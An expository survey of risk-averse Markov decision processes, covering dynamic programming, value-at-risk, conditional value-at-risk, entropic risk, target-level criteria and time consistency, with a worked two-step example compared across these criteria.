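# Risk-averse Markov decision processes: when optimal policies exist and how dynamic programming finds them

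## Markov decision processes, dynamic programming and measures of risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the decision-maker, or agent, observes the state of a system and picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and of the step's cost. Richard Bellman formulated the first such models in the 1950s, and they are now used in operations research, robotics, finance and healthcare.

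In the standard theory the agent minimises the expected total cost, but an average can hide bad outcomes. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a medical treatment that has the best average recovery rate but causes severe side effects in a small group of patients. A risk-averse MDP keeps the model but replaces the expectation with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random cost into a single number and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Dynamic programming, the fast and exact backward recursion used for expected cost, relies on properties of the expectation that most risk measures lack.

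### States, policies and the return

The notation here follows Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. At time $n$ the system is in state $X_n$. The agent chooses an action from the set $D(X_n)$ of actions that the state allows, pays a random cost $C_n \ge 0$, and the system moves to $X_{n+1}$. The joint distribution of $C_n$ and $X_{n+1}$ depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means. The return of a run is its total cost,

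$$R = C_0 + \beta C_1 + \beta^2 C_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The sum may stop after a fixed number of steps (a finite horizon) or go on for ever. In the infinite case $\beta$ has to be below 1. If no single cost exceeds $\bar C$, the return then cannot exceed $\bar C/(1-\beta)$.

A policy is a complete plan of action. Under a history-dependent policy, the most general kind, the action at time $n$ may depend on every state, action and cost so far. Under a Markov policy it depends only on the time and the current state, and a stationary policy is a Markov policy with the same rule at every time. A policy may also randomise, prescribing a probability for each action instead of a single action.

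How much the agent has to remember matters a lot for computation. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{10} = 1024$ stationary policies and $2^{100}$ Markov policies, which is already too many to check one by one. There are far more history-dependent policies, since each possible past can have its own rule.

### The Bellman equation for expected cost

Dynamic programming avoids the search. Write $V_n(x)$ for the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach from state $x$ with $n$ steps left, and set $V_0 = 0$. The Bellman equation computes each of these functions from the one before:

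$$V_{n+1}(x) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, C + \beta V_n(X') \,\big|\, x, a \,\big],$$

where $C$ is the cost of the coming step and $X'$ the state after it.

To see why this holds, take any policy, history-dependent or not, and start it in $x$ with $n+1$ steps left. Its return splits into the first cost and the rest, $C + \beta R'$. The agent can take the expectation in two stages, first over everything that happens after the first step and then over the first step itself:

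$$\mathbb{E}[C + \beta R'] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, C + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[R' \mid C, X'] \,\big].$$

Once $C$ and $X'$ are known, the remaining problem is an ordinary $n$-step problem starting in $X'$. The inner expectation is therefore at least $V_n(X')$, however the policy uses its memory of $C$. Replacing the inner expectation with $V_n(X')$ cannot increase the whole expression, so no policy does better than the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The agent attains this bound by taking a minimising action now and continuing optimally from the next state.

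The argument allows history-dependent policies, but the minimising action depends only on $x$ and the number of steps left. The recursion therefore proves that remembering the past cannot reduce the expected cost. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, the agent evaluates 200 expectations instead of checking each of the $2^{100}$ Markov policies.

The proof relies on two properties of the expectation. The first is the tower property, by which averaging within each branch and then across branches gives the overall average. The second is monotonicity, by which improving the continuation in any state never makes the whole worse. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, extend these ideas beyond the expectation. They show that for any monotone measure of risk, choosing the best continuation separately in each state and then measuring the result gives the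 same value as searching over all continuation plans at once. Together with the analogue of the tower property, which they call recursivity, this yields dynamic programming equations. Petrik (2023), in the lecture slides *Safe RL*, adds two minor requirements that are easy to overlook: adding a known cost must raise the measured risk by exactly that cost, and multiplying the costs by the discount factor must multiply the risk by the same factor.

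For an infinite horizon, the number of steps left never changes, so the Bellman equation becomes a condition on a single function, $V = TV$. The Bellman operator $T$ is the one-step update on the right-hand side of the equation. If two candidate functions differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updates differ by at most $\beta d$. Repeated updating (value iteration) therefore converges to a unique solution from any bounded starting guess, and choosing an action that attains the minimum in each state gives a stationary optimal policy.

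With finitely many actions, the minimum always exists. On general spaces, some conditions are needed, because otherwise the agent might get ever closer to the lowest cost without attaining it. *Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) gives two standard sets of conditions. Both require compact sets of admissible actions, transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action (and, in one version, also with the state), and a mild form of continuity of the one-step reward.

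### Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and entropic risk

For a random cost $X$ and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the value-at-risk is the $\tau$-quantile,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X) = \inf\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \tau\}.$$

At $\tau = 0.95$ it is the smallest amount that the cost stays within at least 95% of the time. How bad the remaining 5% are makes no difference to it. The conditional value-at-risk takes in exactly that part. It is the mean cost over the worst $1-\tau$ share of outcomes, or formally the average of all the quantiles above $\tau$:

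$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{1-\tau} \int_\tau^1 \mathrm{VaR}_t(X)\, dt.$$

As $\tau$ goes to 0, this measure becomes the expectation, and as $\tau$ goes to 1, it becomes the worst possible cost, so a larger $\tau$ means more risk aversion. Bäuerle and Ott call the measure average value-at-risk, and another name for it is expected shortfall.

Minimising VaR and minimising CVaR can lead to different choices even in very simple problems. In an example of Bäuerle and Ott, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.5 and a gamble with a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability. At level 0.5 the gamble has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 2, so an agent who minimises VaR gambles, while one who minimises CVaR accepts the certain cost.

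CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it has four properties. It never falls when costs rise, it shifts by $c$ when a fixed cost $c$ is added, and it scales in proportion when all costs are multiplied by the same positive factor. It is also convex, so the risk of a weighted average of two costs is never greater than the same weighted average of their separate risks. VaR has the first three properties but is not convex. Let two independent costs each be 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each has a VaR of 0 at level 0.5, but their average has a VaR of 0.5, so diversifying increases the VaR.

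*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) points out a drawback of convexity. Mixing a cost $\kappa$ into a distribution with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ can change its CVaR by any amount if $\kappa$ is large enough, but hardly changes its VaR as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the tail probability. This sensitivity is a nuisance if the extreme value comes from a faulty record, but not if it reflects a real catastrophe, which is what the agent wanted to measure.

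The third measure, the entropic risk measure, works through an exponential function:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

For small $\lambda$, the entropic risk is close to the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance, and a larger $\lambda$ means more risk aversion. The measure is not coherent, because it does not scale in proportion to the costs. Doubling every cost gives twice the entropic risk at parameter $2\lambda$, not at $\lambda$, so a change of currency can change the agent's preferences unless $\lambda$ changes with it. Petrik lists this and the difficulty of interpreting $\lambda$ among the reasons the measure is often impractical.

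Notation varies between papers. Here $X$ is a cost and $\tau$ is the level, so a $\tau$ near 1 means great caution. Pichler and colleagues also use costs but write the level as $\alpha$. Shapiro and Li use costs too, but their $\alpha$ is the tail mass $1-\tau$, so $\alpha = 0.95$ in Pichler and colleagues' paper corresponds to $\alpha = 0.05$ in theirs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use rewards, write the tail mass as $\alpha$, and flip the sign so that a larger CVaR is still worse. Petrik also uses rewards and a tail mass $\alpha$ but doesn't flip the sign, so the agent maximises CVaR. Some papers on rewards use $\tau$ for the tail mass.

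### The two-step example

A small problem is enough to show what goes wrong when the agent minimises CVaR. The first cost is 0 or 4, with probability 1/2 each, and the agent has no influence on it. The same state follows in either case. There the agent chooses between a safe action, which costs 2, and a risky one, which costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2. There is no discounting ($\beta = 1$), and the level is $\tau = 0.5$, so the CVaR is the mean of the worst half of the outcomes. (At 0.5 the level and the tail mass coincide, and the numbers below hold under either convention.)

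An agent who remembers the first cost has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Total cost (probability) | Expected cost | CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 (0.5), 6 (0.5) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Always risky | 0 (0.4), 4 (0.4), 8 (0.1), 12 (0.1) | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 4 | 0 (0.4), 6 (0.5), 8 (0.1) | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 4 | 2 (0.5), 4 (0.4), 12 (0.1) | 3.8 | 5.6 |

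The last column is the probability-weighted mean of the largest costs, counted from the top until their probabilities add up to 0.5. For "always risky" these are all of the 12, all of the 8 and a part of the 4 with probability 0.3, so the mean is $(0.1 \cdot 12 + 0.1 \cdot 8 + 0.3 \cdot 4)/0.5 = 6.4$. Splitting an outcome like this is necessary. CVaR is often defined as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions, but Petrik warns that it fails for discrete ones. Under "always safe" the VaR is 2 and every outcome is at least 2, so this definition would give the plain mean of 4, while the CVaR is 6.

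Minimizing expected cost would always mean taking the risky action, since its mean cost of 1.6 is below the safe action's cost of 2 whatever the first cost was. The CVaR is lowest for the policy that takes the safe action after a cost of 0 and the risky one after a cost of 4, although a cautious agent might be expected to do the opposite and gamble when things have gone well. Under this policy, the worst half of the runs are exactly those that began with a cost of 4. The CVaR is the average over that half, and the risky action has the lower average, so the CVaR is $4 + 1.6 = 5.6$. After a first cost of 0, the safe action keeps the total at 2 and out of the worst half, whereas the risky action would sometimes raise it to 8.

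So the best policy must depend on the first cost. A Markov policy cannot, because the state at the second step is the same whatever the first cost was, and the best deterministic Markov policy has a CVaR of 6. Randomizing does not help either. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $p$ regardless of the past, the distribution of the total is a mixture of "always risky" and "always safe". Shapiro and Li note that CVaR is concave in the distribution, which means that the worst half of a pooled set of outcomes is on average at least as bad as the worst halves of the two parts taken separately. The mixture therefore has a CVaR of at least $6.4p + 6(1-p)$, which is never below 6.

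Repeating the calculation for other levels of $\tau$ shows that "always risky" is best below 0.1 and "always safe" is best above 0.6. The best policy depends on the first cost, and so needs memory, only between these levels. The results at the two ends make sense because the risk measure is close to the expectation when $\tau$ is very low and close to the worst case when $\tau$ is high.

Suppose the agent used the Bellman recursion with CVaR in place of the expectation. At the second step, the safe action has a CVaR of 2 and the risky one has a CVaR of 3.2, because its worst half consists of an 8 with probability 0.2 and a 0 with probability 0.3. The recursion would pick the safe action whether the first cost was 0 or 4, and so miss the optimum. Of the two properties behind the Bellman equation, the collapse fails. Under the best policy, the CVaR of the total cost is 2 if the first cost is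 0, and 7.2 if it is 4. The CVaR of these two equally likely numbers is 7.2, but the CVaR of the total cost is 5.6.

Monotonicity holds only in a weak form. If the agent lowers the cost of the continuation in some outcomes and raises it in none, the overall CVaR cannot rise, but it may not fall either, because savings wholly outside the worst share of outcomes leave it unchanged. Bäuerle and Ott give an example in which the agent can either gamble for free, with an even chance of landing in a state that costs 1 at every later step, or pay 0.5 to leave for a state without costs. With two steps, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$, gambling twice and gambling once before paying both have a CVaR of 0.4, the lowest possible for policies that depend only on the time and the current state. Yet if an agent who has survived the first gamble considers the last step on its own, gambling costs 0 and paying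 costs 0.5, so the policy of gambling once before paying is optimal at the start but wasteful later.

This difficulty is usually called time inconsistency. A plan that is optimal at the outset stops being optimal when the agent solves the problem again midway. In the two-step example, an agent who has just incurred a cost of 4 and now applies CVaR to the remaining cost alone abandons the risky action that the original plan prescribed. Pichler and colleagues insist that any claim of time inconsistency depends on how the agent is assumed to measure risk at the later stage. An agent who still cares about the worst half of all runs, as seen from the start, has no reason to switch.

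This choice leads to two kinds of criterion. A static criterion applies the risk measure once, to the distribution of the whole return as seen from the start. The table above uses only static criteria. A nested criterion applies the risk measure at every step to the next step's risk value. The recursion then holds by construction, but the result is generally not the CVaR of the return.

For a few measures, the static and nested values agree when there is no discounting. Pichler and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem of Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer which implies that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the expectation and the worst case have this collapsing property. The entropic risk measure also has it, because $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ is an expectation and therefore collapses. The theorem's restriction to coherent measures does not apply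 to the entropic risk measure, which is not coherent.

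## Exponential utility and target levels, 1972 to 1999

The entropic risk measure was the first alternative to expected cost solved by dynamic programming. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, maximised the "certain equivalent" of the total reward, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the random total. When a risk-averse agent faces costs, this is the same as minimising the entropic risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace the name "risk-sensitive" to this paper, and many authors still reserve it for the exponential criterion.

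### The multiplicative Bellman equation

The logarithm is an increasing function, so a policy that minimises $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$ also minimises $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$. Suppose first that there is no discounting, and split the return into the first cost $C$ and the rest $R'$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (C + R')}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\lambda C}\; \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R'} \mid C, X'] \,\big].$$

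Let $W_n(x)$ be the lowest value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$ that any policy can reach from state $x$ with $n$ steps left, with $W_0 = 1$. The factor $e^{\lambda C}$ is positive, so lowering the inner expectation can only lower the whole, and the argument for expected cost carries over. It gives the multiplicative Bellman equation

$$W_{n+1}(x) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\lambda C}\, W_n(X') \,\big|\, x, a \,\big].$$

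A past cost multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number, so it never changes which continuation is best. The agent therefore doesn't need to remember past costs, and the recursion runs on the original states and evaluates as many expectations as before. Economists call this constant risk aversion, meaning that past gains or losses don't change the agent's attitude to a gamble. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues state in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that the exponential is the only risk-sensitive utility function with this property.

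In the two-step example, the agent compares $e^{2\lambda}$ for the safe action with $0.8 + 0.2e^{8\lambda}$ for the risky one. The first cost appears in neither expression. With $y = e^{2\lambda}$, the two are equal when $y^4 - 5y + 4 = 0$. One solution is $y = 1$, which is the case $\lambda = 0$. Dividing it out leaves $y^3 + y^2 + y = 4$, so $y \approx 1.151$ and $\lambda \approx 0.070$. Below this value the agent always takes the risky action, and above it always the safe one. The entropic risks of the four policies on either side of the switch are:

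| Policy | $\lambda = 0.05$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4.10 | 4.20 |
| Always risky | 3.98 | 4.39 |
| Risky after 0, safe after 4 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 4 | 4.03 | 4.31 |

The policy with the lowest CVaR at level 0.5 uses memory: it chooses the safe action after a cost of 0 and the risky action after a cost of 4. No $\lambda$ makes it the only optimal policy under the entropic risk measure, because for every $\lambda$ the entropic risks of the two policies that use memory lie between those of the two that don't.

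### Discounting makes the policy depend on time

With a discount factor, the return is $C + \beta R'$, and the exponential splits into $e^{\lambda C}$ and $e^{\lambda\beta R'}$. The remaining problem has the same form as the original one, but its risk parameter is $\lambda\beta$ instead of $\lambda$. For an infinite horizon, the Bellman equation therefore links values at different parameters:

$$W(x, \lambda) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, e^{\lambda C}\, W(X', \lambda\beta) \,\big|\, x, a \,\big].$$

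After $n$ steps the effective parameter is $\lambda\beta^n$. The agent still needs no record of past costs, but it must track how many steps have passed, because the best action in a given state can change as the parameter falls. Under expected cost, by contrast, an infinite-horizon problem has a stationary optimal policy under the usual conditions.

Suppose the agent faces the safe-or-risky choice of the two-step example at every step forever, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. The agent switches to the risky action when the effective parameter falls below 0.070. Counting from step 0, the parameter is 0.073 at step 3 and 0.066 at step 4, so the agent plays safe four times and then takes the risky action at every later step. The agent switches because it cares about the spread of the discounted total, and a gamble far in the future adds little to that spread. For small gambles, the entropic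 risk is close to the mean.

A stationary policy can do noticeably worse than the optimal one. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study a repeated lottery with a prize of 7, a discount factor of 0.95 and a risk parameter of 1. (They use rewards and write risk aversion as a negative parameter.) Every second step, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and accept a 20% chance. The optimal policy takes the 20% chance in the first four lotteries and the 80% chance in all later ones. Its value is about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best stationary policy, which always takes the 80% chance.

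Their formula also shows why the agent switches from receiving to paying at the fifth lottery. Paying instead of receiving costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of winning from 20% to 80%. In money at the time of the choice, the better chance is worth 1.38 to the agent in the first lottery, 1.85 in the fourth and 2.02 in the fifth. A risk-neutral agent would value it at 3.99 and pay every time.

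Value iteration still works, but the usual convergence proof needs a change because the update is not a contraction. In the multiplicative form, each update multiplies the next value by $e^{\lambda C}$, which is at least 1 when costs are nonnegative. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the optimal value between two sequences. For costs of at most $\bar C$, one sequence starts from the assumption that all later costs are 0 and the other from the assumption that they are all $\bar C$. After $n$ updates, the corresponding entropic risks differ by $\beta^n \bar C/(1-\beta)$, which goes to 0. This gives them a stopping rule under which the number of iterations grows only logarithmically with the required precision. They label a positive parameter "risk-seeking", but for costs it is the risk-averse case.

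### Why the policy eventually stops changing

Stratton Jaquette worked out much of the discounted theory in the 1970s. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies exist for exponential utility with finitely many states and actions, but that they need not be stationary. His earlier work explains what happens when the risk parameter becomes small. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, compared policies by all the moments of the discounted return, in order. For costs, a moment-optimal policy has the lowest mean. Among the policies with that mean it has the lowest second moment, then the lowest third moment, and so on. The connection with exponential utility comes from the series

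$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}] = 1 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[R^2] + \tfrac{\lambda^3}{6}\, \mathbb{E}[R^3] + \dots$$

When $\lambda$ is very small, the ranking of two policies depends on the first moment on which they differ. Jaquette described his criterion as equivalent to being slightly risk-averse and proved that some stationary policy is moment optimal.

The 2026 paper by Bäuerle and colleagues gives a full proof of the corresponding theorem for exponential utility. For finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount factor below 1, there is a $\lambda_\beta > 0$ and a single stationary policy that is optimal, among all policies and from every starting state, for every risk parameter from 0 to $\lambda_\beta$.

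The proof first compares stationary policies. For each one, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda R}]$ is a convergent power series in $\lambda$ because the return is bounded. The difference between two such series is either zero everywhere or has finitely many zeros in any bounded interval, so its sign stays the same close enough to $\lambda = 0$. There are finitely many states and stationary policies, so one interval works for every comparison, and some stationary policy $u$ is best among the stationary ones throughout that interval.

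It remains to rule out policies that change over time. Suppose that departing from $u$ in some state at the first step, and then following $u$, were better than following $u$ throughout for every small positive $\lambda$. One step later the parameter is $\beta\lambda$, which is also small, so departing again would help again. Repeating this forever gives a stationary policy better than $u$, which is a contradiction. So no single departure helps, and a similar induction shows that no sequence of departures does.

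Jaquette had already stated this theorem in 1973, but Bäuerle and colleagues could not reconstruct two key inequalities in his proof, and they showed that another can fail on the interval he used. They repair the proof by shortening the interval before considering departures from $u$. As far as they know, nobody had reproduced the original proof in the meantime.

Whatever $\lambda$ the agent starts with, $\lambda\beta^n$ falls below $\lambda_\beta$ after finitely many steps, and the agent can use $u$ from then on. An optimal policy is therefore eventually stationary, meaning that it is a finite list of decision rules followed by one permanent rule. The list can be long. In the repeated safe-or-risky problem with $\beta = 0.9$, the permanent rule starts at step 4 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and at step 26 for $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.99$, it starts at step 265.

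The theorem also gives no general lower bound on $\lambda_\beta$. Bäuerle and colleagues construct a choice between two lotteries in which the more volatile one has a mean higher by $(\beta - \tfrac12)^2$. For $\beta$ near ½, the more volatile lottery remains optimal only up to a risk parameter of about $12.5(\beta - \tfrac12)^2$, or roughly 0.001 at $\beta = 0.51$. At $\beta = \tfrac12$, the means are equal and the less volatile lottery is optimal from 0 to about 3.49. So "sufficiently small" can mean extremely small when two policies have nearly the same mean. The restriction to finite models also matters, because in some problems with infinitely many states, no optimal policy ever becomes stationary.

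Without discounting, the risk parameter stays constant over time, and the natural criterion for an infinite horizon is the long-run entropic risk per step. Howard and Matheson gave a policy iteration method for it. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, show that a stationary policy is optimal in finite models if the system mixes well enough for the effect of its starting state to disappear. The long-run risk of a stationary policy is then $1/\lambda$ times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entries are the transition probabilities multiplied by $e^{\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the cost in the current state.

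### Maximising the probability of reaching a target

Another line of work uses a target-level criterion, which fixes the desired total in advance and maximises the probability of meeting it. The target is a minimum for rewards and, for costs, a budget $s$ that the return must not exceed. Moritz (2014), in *Target Value Criterion in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates why an agent might care about this probability. He simulated a three-state problem under the policy with the highest expected reward, and the total fell short of its expectation about 70% of the time.

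The return $C + \beta R'$ stays within the budget exactly when $R' \le (s - C)/\beta$. After the first step, the agent therefore faces the same kind of problem with a new budget. If $P_n(x, s)$ is the highest probability of success with $n$ steps left, then

$$P_{n+1}(x, s) = \max_{a \in D(x)} \mathbb{E}\big[\, P_n\big(X',\, (s - C)/\beta\big) \,\big|\, x, a \,\big],$$

where $P_0(x, s)$ is 1 if $s \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. A probability is the expectation of a variable that is 1 on success and 0 on failure, so the two-stage argument for expected cost applies once the budget is part of the state. Unlike with exponential utility, the past now matters, but the agent can compress all of it into one number.

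In the two-step example with a budget of 4, if the first cost is 0, the whole budget remains and the safe action is certain to succeed. If the first cost is 4, nothing remains and only the risky action can succeed, with probability 0.8. The best policy therefore takes the safe action after 0 and the risky action after 4, which also minimises CVaR at level 0.5. It succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 for "always risky" and 0.5 for "always safe".

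The criterion does not measure how far the agent exceeds its budget. If the budget is 3 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, it has failed, and further costs do not change the criterion's value. The safe action and a gamble that might cost 8 are then equally good under the criterion.

The idea of using a summary of the past as a state is older than this literature. In 1977 the economist David Kreps applied it to decision problems whose utility functions depend on the whole history. D. J. White analysed value iteration for target levels in 1993, and Bouakiz and Kebir derived an optimality equation for them in 1995. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, credit Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) with a version for costs, in which the agent maximises the probability of keeping its cost within a threshold. Wu and Lin (1999) proved that an optimal policy exists for a finite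 horizon and, according to Moritz, gave sufficient conditions for a policy to be optimal over an infinite one.

The infinite horizon is harder here because the discount factor appears only inside the budget. Nothing in the equation shrinks the difference between two candidate value functions, so the standard contraction argument does not apply. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, report that White nevertheless proved convergence for each state and target separately. They also show that tracking the extra number can take a lot of computation, because the value function jumps at certain targets and the jumps multiply with each iteration. One of their problems has three states, three actions and a discount factor of only 0.05, which makes later rewards almost irrelevant. After eight iterations, they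 counted 10,857 jumps for one state and bounded the error there by 0.003.

Solving the target problem for every budget also solves the problem of minimising VaR. The lowest achievable VaR at level $\tau$ is the smallest budget whose best success probability is at least $\tau$. In the two-step example, this probability is 0.4 for budgets from 0 up to 2, 0.5 from 2 up to 4, 0.9 from 4 up to 6, and 1 from 6 upwards. The lowest VaR is therefore 4 at level 0.9 and 6 at level 0.95. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) develops the same idea for rewards over a finite horizon. An outer search varies the target, and an inner problem on augmented states minimises the probability of missing it.

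## Risk measures applied at every step, 2006 to 2010

Exponential utility and the target-level criterion are both expectations of a fixed function of the return, so the agent can still average in two stages. CVaR is not such an expectation, because the cut-off beyond which costs count depends on the distribution of the return, and therefore on the policy the agent is trying to find. Other coherent risk measures raise the same difficulty. Artzner and colleagues published the coherence axioms in 1999. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro (2008) described general agreement on how to use such measures in a single decision, but several competing approaches to sequential decisions.

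One can keep the criterion and add information to the state, as the target-level recursion does, or change the criterion so that a Bellman equation holds on the original states. Andrzej Ruszczyński took the second approach for MDPs in 2010 by applying a risk measure at every step instead of once to the whole return. The argument for this approach rests on time consistency, which researchers had defined in different ways.

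### Definitions of time consistency

*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* calls the idea that an agent should stick to its original plan "rather vague", because it does not specify what the agent is optimising at the later stage.

Boda and Filar (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, started from Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal for the problem that remains. They gave an example in which CVaR violates this principle and proposed a "target-percentile" measure that satisfies it. In the two-step example with a budget of 4, the original plan remains optimal after a first cost of 4 because the later objective includes the remaining budget.

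Shapiro's definition is stricter about what the later objective may depend on. An optimal decision in a given state should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Formally, the agent has an objective for the remaining costs at every point in the scenario tree, and any policy that is optimal at one point must stay optimal at every point that follows it, as judged by the objective at that later point.

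Static CVaR fails this test. Suppose the first cost in the two-step example is 10 or 4 instead of 0 or 4. An agent that has just incurred a cost of 4 faces the same choices and future costs as before, but its best action changes. The lowest CVaR at level 0.5 is now 11.6, and the agent reaches it only by playing safe after 4, where the original plan took the risky action. The runs that begin with a cost of 10 now make up the worst half, and a gamble after 4 could only raise that half's average by adding a total of 12 to it.

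Shapiro showed that static CVaR still has dynamic programming equations if the agent chooses an extra number at the start and carries it along. He nevertheless considered the problem inconsistent, because the best value of that number depends on every scenario, including those later ruled out. Bäuerle and Ott included such a number in the state and considered the same criterion time-consistent. The two views differ only in what the agent may remember, not in the mathematics. Shapiro also stressed that an agent can still carry out an inconsistent policy.

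Another kind of definition concerns the risk measure itself, without reference to policies. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* contrasts this approach with Shapiro's and studies how the two are related. *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization* (Ruszczyński, 2014) uses a version in which the agent compares two streams of costs. If the streams agree up to some date, and the first is never riskier than the second from that date on, then the first must not be riskier today.

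Static CVaR fails here too. In the original two-step example, once the agent knows the first cost, "always safe" is never riskier than "safe after 0, risky after 4". After a cost of 0, both policies have a remaining CVaR of 2. After a cost of 4, the remaining CVaR is 2 for "always safe" and 3.2 for the other policy. But measured from the start, "always safe" is riskier, with a CVaR of 6 against 5.6.

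### The nested criterion and its Bellman equation

Ruszczyński's definition almost forces a particular form on the criterion. Take any stream of costs and replace everything after the coming step with a single payment equal to its risk as the agent will assess it then. From that later point the two streams are equally risky, so by time consistency they are equally risky now. Repeating the replacement gives

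$$\rho_0\big(C_0 + \rho_1\big(C_1 + \rho_2(C_2 + \dots)\big)\big),$$

where each $\rho_n$ measures the risk of one step, given what the agent knows at time $n$. The argument needs only that a known cost adds exactly its own amount to the risk and that a stream of zeros has no risk.

This alone does not produce a Bellman equation on the original states, because $\rho_n$ may depend on the whole history, as when an agent becomes more cautious after a run of losses. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, describe this as the fundamental difficulty of the nested form. The remedy from 2010 is a Markov assumption on the risk measures. The one-step risk may depend on the current state, the probabilities of the next state, and the costs and values attached to the possible next states, but not on how the agent reached the current state. The CVaR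 level may therefore differ between states, but it can't respond to past costs.

Under this assumption, the lowest nested risk with $n+1$ steps left satisfies

$$V_{n+1}(x) = \min_{a \in D(x)} \rho\big[\, C + \beta V_n(X') \,\big|\, x, a \,\big].$$

The proof for expected cost also works here. It still relies on monotonicity but does not require the tower property, because the criterion is already defined stage by stage.

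For an infinite horizon with $\beta < 1$, suppose two candidate value functions differ by at most $d$ in every state. Replacing one with the other raises the one-step risk by at most $\beta d$, because monotonicity limits the increase to what adding $\beta d$ to every outcome would cause, which is exactly $\beta d$. This bound still holds after minimizing over actions, so the updated functions differ by at most $\beta d$. Therefore, as with expected cost, the equation $V = TV$ has a unique bounded solution, value iteration converges to it, and choosing a minimizing action in each state gives a stationary optimal policy.

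For general state spaces, Ruszczyński assumes that action sets are compact, costs are lower semicontinuous, transition probabilities vary continuously, and the risk measure satisfies a continuity condition.

Policy iteration also carries over, although evaluating a fixed policy is harder than for expected cost. The equations are nonlinear instead of linear, and they have kinks where the set of worst outcomes changes. Ruszczyński solves them with a specialised Newton method, which uses the fact that a coherent risk measure can be written as a maximum of expectations over a set of alternative probabilities. Each round fixes the alternative probabilities that are worst for the current guess, solves the resulting linear equations, and then updates the probabilities. He proved that this inner method and the policy iteration around it both converge.

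Later work widened the class of one-step measures. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove that a unique solution and a stationary optimal policy exist for nested optimised certainty equivalents, a family that includes CVaR and the entropic risk measure. For bounded rewards, their conditions are the same as in the risk-neutral case. They also report that Bäuerle and Glauner (2022) established optimality equations and optimal policies for nested convex risk measures with unbounded costs.

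### The two-step example under nested CVaR

At the second step, the risky action has a CVaR of 3.2 and the safe action 2, so the nested recursion always picks the safe one. The four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Risk value if the first cost is 0 | Risk value if the first cost is 4 | Nested CVaR | Static CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Always risky | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
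| Risky after 0, safe after 4 | 3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Safe after 0, risky after 4 | 2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

Suppose an agent wants to minimize the average cost over the worst half of all runs but uses the nested recursion as a substitute. It gets an average of 6, although another policy attains 5.6. That policy ties for last under the nested criterion. The two criteria also disagree at other levels. The nested agent always takes the risky action when $\tau$ is below 0.2 and always takes the safe action when $\tau$ is above it, while the static optimum depends on the first cost when $\tau$ is between 0.1 and 0.6.

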